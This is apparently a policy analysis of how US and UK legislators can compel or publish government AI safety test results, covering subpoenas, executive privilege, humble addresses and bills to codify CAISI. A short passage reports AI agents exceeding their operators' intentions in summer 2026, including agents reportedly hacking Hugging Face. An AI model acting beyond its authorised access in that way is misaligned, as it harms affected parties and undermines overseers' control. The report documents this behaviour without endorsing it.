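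GAO, which audits agencies on behalf of Congress, can sue an agency that refuses it records. The president or the White House budget director can block access to some records, including internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO must also protect confidential material as strictly as the agency that supplied it. By auditing CAISI, GAO could probably find out how many evaluations the center had finished, how many reports it had held back and who made that decision. An audit would be a less reliable way to get an individual model's score published.

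The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate the reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing, or check whether anyone had altered a finding. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their departments. A president can easily remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

A resolution of inquiry asks the president or a department head for facts or documents, but even if it passes, it is only a formal request. It appeals to the minority because any member can try to force a vote in the full House if the committee doesn't act within 14 legislative days. The majority can avoid this by having the committee report the resolution unfavorably, or by changing the rules, as House Republicans did in 2025 when they suspended the deadline for about five months.

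Minority members can also use a 1928 law that requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. In 2020, the D.C. Circuit let House members sue under that law. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so it's unclear whether courts will enforce the law.

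The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 could be more useful because it requires the Commerce Department to provide information obtained under its export regulations when the chair or ranking member of a relevant committee asks for it. Warren used the law in July 2026 to demand records about AI chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

The Act might also apply to some AI testing records, because the department used export rules against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It probably covers whatever Anthropic told the export-control bureau during that dispute. It is less likely to cover a CAISI evaluation, since the center gets its access through testing agreements. The committee couldn't publish confidential information obtained this way unless the full committee decided that keeping it secret was against the national interest.

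### What a subpoena can and can't force

Most House committees let their chair issue a subpoena alone. A Senate chair usually needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, which would be easy to show for CAISI because Congress is considering bills about it.

The administration's main legal defense would be executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. The claim is strongest for communications with the president and close White House advisers, and weaker for an agency's internal deliberations. It generally doesn't cover facts that the agency can separate from those deliberations. A failure rate measured by NIST staff doesn't fit well as either a presidential communication or an agency deliberation.

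Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request for the White House review framework. He argued that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This is only partly right, since an agency can't assert the privilege against Congress on its own, but the president can assert it over the agency's papers.

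CAISI's growing ties to the White House could strengthen such a claim. Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center around April 2026, according to a report relayed by Reuters. Former officials have since said that a White House office asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In 2004 the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the presidential communications privilege to agency staff outside the White House. If CAISI officials move to the White House and write for the president's advisers, the privilege could cover more of their work. Reports that NIST already holds shouldn't become privileged just because their authors change offices.

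If an official defies a subpoena, the committee can ask its chamber to hold that person in contempt. Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The department has long held that it won't prosecute officials who withhold documents because the president has claimed privilege.

Either chamber can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. The statute that allows the Senate to do so excludes federal officials who assert a governmental privilege. The House has no such statute and has instead voted to authorize lawsuits, which tend to take years.

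In April 2019 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Commerce Department for records about a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. Trump claimed privilege, and in July the House held Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross in contempt. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, so the House sued. The committee got the disputed documents only after the administration had changed, and it published some of them in July 2022, more than three years after the subpoena. If a dispute over an AI test result took that long, most of the interest in the model would be gone before it ended. The subpoena would also have lapsed, because House subpoenas expire with each two-year Congress.

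Many disputes end sooner in a compromise. For instance, the agency might let committee staff read the records in its offices or give them copies with some passages blacked out.

### Getting the finding from the developer

A committee could also subpoena the developer, which often has its own copy of the finding. A private company can't claim executive privilege, and a confidentiality clause in the testing agreement wouldn't normally excuse it from complying. The Senate's subpoena enforcement statute covers private companies.

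The administration could still try to intervene. In the 1970s a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for government letters requesting national security wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. In *United States v. AT&T* (1976 and 1977), the D.C. Circuit avoided ruling outright for either branch and pushed them to negotiate. A dispute over a classified jailbreak might go the same way. If the finding were an unclassified score, the administration would have a harder time explaining why a company could read it but a congressional committee couldn't.

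Developers sometimes answer Congress without a subpoena. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses at the companies. The questions did not cover government tests. Both companies supplied some information within about three weeks, but Casar complained that neither had met the standard of transparency the members had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

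### How a committee can publish what it receives

A committee can publish a document in a report, in a hearing record or online. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and entered them in the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected what he did at the meeting but not his arrangement with a private publisher.

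The chambers' own rules are stricter. Under House rules, a committee must vote before anyone releases evidence it took in closed session. Classified material is harder to release. The intelligence committees have a procedure that lets the president object and can end in a vote of the full chamber. Other committees normally ask the executive branch to declassify the material. Members who ignore the rules risk discipline by their colleagues.

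Whether the public sees a finding depends on the committee as well as the agency. A committee chair might keep a bad score private to protect an unpatched product, or because the administration provided it on condition that it stay private. The chair could also publish only the parts that suit one party.

### What members have asked for since 2023

The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, first asked about research funding at the new institute. Its leaders from both parties wrote to NIST's director on December 14, 2023, six weeks after President Joe Biden's order on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted details of how the institute would award money and who would oversee it. NIST hadn't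 disclosed which groups it intended to fund, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as the think tank RAND, citing two people familiar with the plans. The institute hadn't published an evaluation yet, so the committee had no findings to request.

The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP later asked the institute, while it still had its original name, to assess the most advanced Chinese systems and compare them with American ones, according to the committee. CAISI's later reports largely did that. They are the clearest case of the center publishing what members wanted, and they didn't require it to publish anything unfavorable about an American company.

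The Jackpot's *House Members Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on DOGE-related Job Cuts at NIST* describes another letter, in which 22 House members asked Lutnick to explain the loss of 70 probationary workers at NIST.

In January 2026 Kratsios testified before a House Science subcommittee. Its chair, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called CAISI's model evaluations "essential" for regulators and announced a bill to codify the center, according to MeriTalk. Kratsios supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards.

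The reported June instruction to stop publishing drew a protest from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. On June 26, 2026, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that open findings help the whole research community. He asked them to let CAISI keep working and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). The two men were the right recipients if Lutnick had already invited them to help run the center. Budd's letter came before the August inquiries that the Associated Press treats as the start of Congress's interest in the halt. But he wrote as an individual senator, set no deadline and took his examples from CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

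Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also emphasized China in an August 13 letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) warned that CAISI's leadership gap was dangerous and noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". CAISI could have addressed all of his concerns about Chinese models without publishing its results for American ones.

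The export controls on Anthropic's models prompted the congressional request that came closest to seeking a domestic testing finding. On June 18, Obernolte, another Republican and two Democrats wrote to Lutnick about the decision to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They asked about the department's legal authority, review process and technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the restrictions, so a relevant government evaluation probably exists.

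In August, five Democratic senators were still complaining about the "undisclosed national security concern" behind the controls. According to their letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), officials had later described the concern as a "narrow jailbreak finding", which is close to a one-line summary of document (c).

### Members' demands for the review framework

The same five senators asked nine questions about how the government decides to restrict a model, but they didn't ask for any model's test results. They sent the questions to six officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One question was about CAISI's role, and another was about how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. A third was about how the administration records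 the changes it tells developers to make to their models, so that it complies with FOIA and other records laws.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Mitchell that the White House's decision to keep the finished framework secret was "disappointing".

Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal then asked the Treasury on September 28 to explain the secret testing arrangements. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that they wrote again in early October to Bessent, Lutnick and other officials. The second letter requested drafts of the executive order, records of contacts with technology companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that Cairncross's office had reportedly sent to the industry, according to Li Dan's *共和党斥AI危险论*, a Chinese-language news report. It also asked what the tests measure, which benchmarks they use and what happens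 when a model fails. The senators wanted answers by October 19. On October 30, in the separate FOIA lawsuit, the government refused to release the framework.

The senators' interest in drafts dated from a hearing in June. The day after Trump signed the order, Bessent told Senator Mark Warner that it differed from an earlier draft only in a shorter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse. Warner replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary", FedScoop reported. Warren and Blumenthal's letter described a May draft that would have required a 60-day government evaluation followed by 75 days of use by a limited group, and would have let the government block a dangerous model. These three accounts may refer to different drafts, and without the documents the senators had no good way to check what Bessent had told them.

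Unanswered letters are a broader problem at Commerce. On October 16 the House Science Committee Democrats posted another letter to Lutnick, in which they demanded a response to "outstanding oversight requests".

Most of the 2026 letters asked how the government tests models, who runs the process or why CAISI had gone quiet. Those questions could have been answered fully without disclosing a score. A member who wants a finding should name the model and request the final evaluation that CAISI sent to the developer.

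### Who can issue subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026 and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Republicans chair the committees until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control.

Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which also oversees NIST. In October she proposed that the government test frontier models continuously and that developers publicly disclose risks, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, could schedule hearings instead of requesting them.

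The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes, so Trump can stop a bill that would force CAISI to publish. He can't veto a subpoena, which Democrats can approve in committee over Republican objections. They may have some Republican support, since Budd and Obernolte have both pressed for more openness, and a bipartisan request would be harder to dismiss as an attack on the president.

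Congress divides responsibility for AI among committees for science, commerce, banking, intelligence and the armed forces. The administration can therefore tell one committee that another is handling the matter. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee drawn from both chambers. That committee would need its own subpoena power to be of much use here.

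### The example file under a committee subpoena

Suppose the House Science Committee subpoenas all five documents from NIST, and the president is reluctant to release them.

| Document | What the committee would probably get | Whether the public would see it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | The full text; a privilege claim would be weak because the developer negotiated and signed it | Probably, if the committee wants to publish |
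| (b) Developer's technical details | Access under conditions, perhaps in a reading room | Almost certainly not |
| (c) Scores and conclusion | The finding, unless the president is willing to fight over it; a classified version would go to members and cleared staff | Yes if unclassified and the committee votes to publish; otherwise perhaps a declassified summary |
| (d) Method of the bypass | A closed briefing, or a supervised look at the document | No, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw |
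| (e) Internal memo | The facts, with a long dispute over the advice | Perhaps years later |

A committee could get document (c) even if the testing agreement is a CRADA. The five-year secrecy rule doesn't expressly limit what NIST can give a committee, though a cautious NIST lawyer might still ask for a subpoena first.

Document (e) is the most likely to cause a long fight, because it contains advice and may have gone to the White House. The administration would prefer to argue about the whole file at once, so that a reasonable claim to withhold the memo also delays the release of the score. A chair who wants results quickly could subpoena (a) and (c) first and demand (e) separately. If NIST still stalled, the committee could subpoena the developer for its copy of (c).

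## What Parliament can demand from the UK institute and what it has obtained

The House of Commons can call for any document AISI holds, including ones the government could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers generally accept that such a demand binds them, but the Commons can only make one by majority vote, and the government usually has the majority. Select committees, the cross-party groups of members who scrutinize the government, can ask for a finding at any time but have little power to make a minister hand it over.

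Between 2024 and December 2026, members learned which developers let AISI test models before release, and a minister offered one committee more detail about the tests. Members' efforts don't appear to have made any unpublished test result public. The government hasn't introduced a bill on AISI.

### Written questions and audits

Any MP or peer can send a minister a written question, and the answer goes on the public record. Replies normally take about a week in the Commons and two in the Lords. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should be as open as possible, and one who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. But nobody can force a minister to give a fuller answer, and a minister who refuses on commercial or security grounds usually faces only some criticism.

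The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs. It chooses its own subjects and publishes its reports. It can examine how well departments spend money but can't question the merits of their policies. An audit of AISI could show how many tests led to a published report, but it probably wouldn't include an individual model's failure rate.

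### What a committee can order

Most select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that committee can "require the submission of written evidence and documents". For companies and private individuals in the UK, this power is close to a subpoena. In November 2018 a Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. An American software executive who had copies was visiting London, so the committee ordered him to hand them over and published them the next month. But Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed abroad and declined to appear before the committee.

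Committees have less power over the government. They can't order members of either House to attend, and nearly all ministers are members. By long practice, they also leave formal demands for a department's papers to the full House. They can summon a civil servant, such as AISI's director. But under the Osmotherly Rules, government guidance that Parliament has never approved, officials speak on behalf of their ministers, who decide what they may reveal.

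If a witness defies an order, the committee can ask the House to find them in contempt, but the penalty is mostly embarrassment. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and he was working in Downing Street by that summer.

Committees can hear evidence in private, accept papers in confidence and black out passages before publication. Parliamentary privilege protects them from lawsuits over what they publish. Ministers know this, so they would probably insist on conditions before sending anything sensitive.

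### The humble address

The Commons' strongest tool is the humble address, a motion asking the monarch to have ministers give the House particular papers. In practice, the Commons is demanding the papers from the government. No court will enforce the demand, but ministers who ignore it risk being found in contempt of Parliament.

On November 13, 2018, the Commons demanded the government's full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The government offered a summary instead. On December 4, MPs voted 311 to 293 to hold ministers in contempt, and the government published the attorney general's advice the next day. A freedom-of-information requester would have had little chance of getting the advice, especially within three weeks.

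That government had no majority of its own. The present Labour government has a large one, so an address on AISI would need either the government's consent or a big rebellion by Labour MPs. Even a successful vote might not secure everything MPs asked for. In September 2019 MPs demanded the plans for a no-deal Brexit along with advisers' private messages. Ministers published the plans, refused to hand over the messages and suffered no penalty.

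The motion has to describe documents that exist. In November 2017 MPs demanded studies of how Brexit would affect 58 sectors of the economy. The government replied that it had no studies in the form MPs had described, and officials compiled about 850 pages instead. The committee that received them published most of the material but left out the sections on companies' views. MPs might also choose not to publish the developer's technical details, document (b) in the example file.

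The Commons can also use an address to have secret papers sent to a smaller group. In February 2026 it demanded papers about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. MPs agreed that any papers that could harm national security or international relations should go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can read classified material. The prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of that committee's published reports.

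### What ministers have said about access to models

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of AI*. The committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and give its reasons. A company that allowed testing and then failed the test could still have remained anonymous.

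Labour won the election that July, so a new government had to respond. It doesn't appear to have named any developer as refusing. Ministers have been more willing to say how many models have been tested. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reported an early count, and in October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an MP that AISI had tested more than 30 models.

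Parliament obtained less from questions about particular companies. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Google had kept its international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answering for the government, Clark (2025) said in *Google* that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was talking to the major developers. Some lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on transparency, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*.

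On January 2, 2026, an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan refused to give a "running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", but said AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

In March the department received another question, closer to a request for a finding, about what information it held on AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok. Narayan (2026) repeated the refusal but left out the line about publishing results. He neither confirmed nor denied that an assessment existed.

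Grok came up again on May 20, when the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release testing had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

In July, Narayan answered much of the January question in person. He told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said AISI had evaluated all of those companies' recent "core frontier models", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He did not list xAI or Meta. His answer makes it harder to believe that naming the developers in January would have done any damage.

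At the same hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked about the quality of the tests. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and pointed to the developers' safety documents. He then offered to share "further detail on the pretty full set of evaluations" with the committee.

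This is the most promising offer any minister has made to Parliament about AISI's findings. Narayan didn't say whether the detail would include unfavorable scores, or whether the committee could publish it.

### The hearings of autumn 2026

The same committee had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on September 7 (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He complained that AISI had left a July request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. He asked for another date but didn't threaten a formal order.

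Ministers were more forthcoming about incidents that were already public. On the day of Byrne's letter, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several cases over the summer, including one at AISI itself. Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, had asked him what the government made of OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she told him that she intended to publish his reply. Any chair can do this, and it puts slightly more pressure on a minister to answer clearly.

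By then Byrne's committee had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It invited AISI and four developers to a hearing on October 13. The committee planned to ask about mandatory testing and incident reports, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). De Zoete appeared with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The developers' representatives spoke just before them.

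The committee's formal job is to examine the business department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The government could use this as an excuse to redirect awkward questions, but it didn't in October, when the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant attended.

The day after the hearing, the committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI. Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on November 18. It praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independently verify companies' safety claims and halt a release. None of the ten headings concerns publishing AISI's own findings. The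 government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its response is due in January 2027.

### How the plan for a statute faded

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. The campaign group ControlAI says the government, in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also promised to make AISI a statutory body.

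By the summer of 2025 ministers had changed their emphasis. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied on July 18, under the heading *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October a peer asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions, and the government stressed the institute's scientific research in a reply under the same heading.

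In February 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said he had seen no reason to reform its institutional design but would keep the question under review (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). In July he told Byrne's committee that he wasn't ruling out a statute. On September 23, after the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.

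According to Rough's briefing, by October 2026 the government had still not introduced the legislation on powerful models that it promised in 2024. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make rules on AI safety, especially on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used those powers.

No government text would make AISI publish findings, protect it from ministers or let it compel access to a model. Kyle's plan pointed toward independence for AISI and the manifesto toward duties on developers, but neither included a duty to publish test results.

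The Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in 2023 and again in 2025, but neither version became law. The bill would have created a new AI Authority and required companies to let accredited auditors examine their systems. It wouldn't have established AISI in law or required it to publish its evaluations.

Members could still try to amend another bill. Byrne's committee plans to compare the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it hears on testing and incident reports (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). An amendment on AISI would have to fall within the bill's scope and would need the government's support or a rebellion to pass.

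### The argument over a voluntary institute

Narayan argues that testing should stay voluntary because it works. He told MPs in July that he knew of no country outside the United States that used a statute to get access to models before release. He said Britain had access because developers valued AISI's expertise, even though the companies weren't incorporated in the UK and didn't train their models there. He called that access "very tenuous" and thought any change should have to be shown to work better. He also pointed out that a British law couldn't stop capable Chinese models from spreading once anyone could download them.

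Maynard replied that this left the country dependent on the "good graces of the Americans". Anthropic soon reportedly decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its launch, which supported his point. A British statute might not have changed that decision, since Parliament has little power over an American company before it sells a product in the UK. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale, but developers might then release their models later in Britain, or not at all.

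Others want more than a power of access. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, but notes that the science and standards are immature and that people disagree about when to act.

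Most of this argument is about access, but Parliament could leave testing voluntary and still require AISI to publish its conclusions, or at least give them to a committee. The objection that developers might stop cooperating applies here too, though OpenAI has kept cooperating despite AISI's unflattering reports.

### The example file under a committee order and a humble address

If a committee asks the Cabinet Office for all five documents and ministers refuse, the committee could order the developer's London office to hand over its own copies, but it could not reach papers or executives in California. The Commons could instead pass a humble address for the file. The table assumes that the address has majority support and provides for sensitive papers to go to a committee in confidence.

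| Document | Committee | Humble address |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | Probably a copy, perhaps in confidence; the developer's London office may also have one | Publication of most of the text |
| (b) Developer's technical details | A private briefing at most | A confidential copy for a committee, which would be unlikely to publish it |
| (c) Scores and conclusion | Whatever the minister agrees to share, or the developer's copy if it is in the UK | Probably publication within weeks, unless ministers can show a security risk |
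| (d) Method of the bypass | A private briefing, if anything | The Intelligence and Security Committee might see it, but the public would not |
| (e) Internal memo | Almost certainly a refusal, and the developer has no copy | Within the House's power, but the document ministers would fight hardest to keep |

An address that asked only for (a) and (c) would be more likely to pass. Government MPs could support it without voting to expose a company's secrets or officials' advice, and ministers would find it harder to argue that publication would help attackers.

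## What the bills to codify the US institute say about publishing findings

Four proposals from 2026 would establish CAISI in statute and keep its tests voluntary. None would require CAISI to publish a finding about a named model. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which has gone furthest, would let the director publish some evaluations but would keep information that developers provide secret unless they consent. If courts read that secrecy rule broadly, it would cover CAISI's own scores and conclusion, document (c) in the example file, and a requester would be less likely to get them than under current law.

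The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. It was one of 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, expires, but the wording still matters because sponsors often reintroduce the same text.

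### The 2024 bills and their successors

In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to put a version of the institute into law. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the House bill, which would have created a center to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, with two colleagues. Neither bill became law.

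Young reintroduced the Senate bill in February 2026 as S. 3952, again with Cantwell's support. In April, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broad package that starts by codifying CAISI. Obernolte then produced two more versions. He and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Two weeks later, he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with Valerie Foushee, the committee's chairman Brian Babin and two other Republicans.

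Obernolte put his name to three proposed CAISI statutes in less than two months. Both June versions had a secrecy clause that the April version lacked.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary government tests; compulsory private audits of large developers | Voluntary |
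| Publishing evaluations | No duty; power to release combined results that identify nobody | No duty and no express power | No duty or express power for the center's own evaluations; duty to publish summaries of private audits | No duty; the director "may" publish some evaluations |
| Confidentiality | FOIA exemption for whatever the company considers confidential | No FOIA exemption; governments can't use the information to regulate the company | FOIA exemption for information from developers and evaluators; publication only with their consent; no regulatory use | The same as the Great American AI Act |
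| Regular reports to Congress | Annual, on what the center's consortium contributes | Annual, on budget and goals | Annual, on budget, foreign competition and new AI capabilities | Annual, on budget, foreign competition and new AI capabilities |
| Funding | No figure for the center | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
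| Sunset | None for the center | Six years | Three years | Five years |
| Status | Introduced February 26, 2026, and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Introduced April 27, 2026, and sent to seven House committees | Discussion draft | Approved in committee June 25, 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |

The funding figures are authorizations, which permit spending but don't provide the money.

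### S. 3952: the company decides what is confidential

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would exempt from FOIA any content "deemed confidential by the contributing private sector person". A judge can currently reject a company's claim of confidentiality, but under the bill the company's label would be final.

The bill also allows only the company and the center to access such content. Read literally, this would stop CAISI from passing a developer's technical details to the NSA or UK AISI, even though it works with experts from both governments. It would also give the administration an argument for refusing a congressional committee's request for those details.

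The bill would let the director release "aggregated, deidentified information" to the public. That might allow something like AISI's trends report, but not a score for a single model. The bill doesn't settle whether the center could publish named results from its own tests. A developer could argue that permission to release anonymous results implies a ban on releasing named ones. The stronger reading is that the permission doesn't apply to results the center produced itself, because it appears in a subsection about companies' confidential content.

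S. 3952 would set up a second testing program, run by NIST and the Energy Department, in which developers could volunteer their foundation models. The same secrecy rules would apply. After three years the two departments would report to Congress on how well the program had encouraged collaboration, but wouldn't have to include what the tests found.

### H.R. 8516: no secrecy clause

The American Leadership in AI Act would leave FOIA as it is. It would bar governments from regulating a company using information that the company shared with the center, and it would not require anyone to share data. The outcome of a request for document (c) would still depend on FOIA's existing exemptions, mainly on whether the score was "obtained from a person".

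This bill also has a scientific integrity clause that could help someone who wants findings published, although NIST already has an integrity policy. The center's staff would have to follow policies made under the 2007 America COMPETES Act, which calls for federal scientists to exchange results openly and aims to prevent the suppression of those results. Employees, companies and members of the public could report violations anonymously. If officials told the center to stop publishing, as they reportedly did in June 2026, a staff member could complain this way. The complaint wouldn't force anyone to release a report, but it would create a record of the dispute.

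Criticism of the bill focused on larger questions. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wanted Congress to begin with mandatory testing and warned it not to use the bill as an excuse to override state laws.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Only one section covers CAISI. Other parts cover jobs, education, research and cybersecurity, and the draft would override some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would also renew the 2015 cybersecurity law that the government relied on to withhold the White House review framework from Protect Democracy.

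Section 102 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would give the center 27 duties, including evaluations of American and foreign systems. The section has no clause on publishing those evaluations. Information from developers would be exempt from FOIA, and the center could publish it only with the developers' consent.

CAISI would, however, have to publish periodic summaries of the combined findings from private audits, redacted to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would hire a licensed auditor twice a year, and the auditor would report to CAISI.

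The audit reports themselves would probably stay secret. The secrecy clause covers information that comes from any organization able to develop or evaluate advanced AI, which would normally include an auditor. Taken literally, the clause would prevent the center from even summarizing an audit without the auditor's consent. A court would presumably rule that the specific duty to publish summaries overrides the clause, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by fixing the text.

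Under the draft, disclosure is more likely to come from the developer. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish each assessment of "catastrophic risk" it had made under its own safety framework, including the results and how far any third party was involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

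A developer that used CAISI's test as one of the assessments in its framework would have to publish the result, but it could probably leave the result out if it treated the test as separate, voluntary help to the government. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have to explain each redaction and keep the redacted text for at least five years. For the example file, the developer's publication could reveal the substance of document (c) even though CAISI published nothing. This would work only for failures that create a catastrophic risk, which excludes a jailbreak that produces insults.

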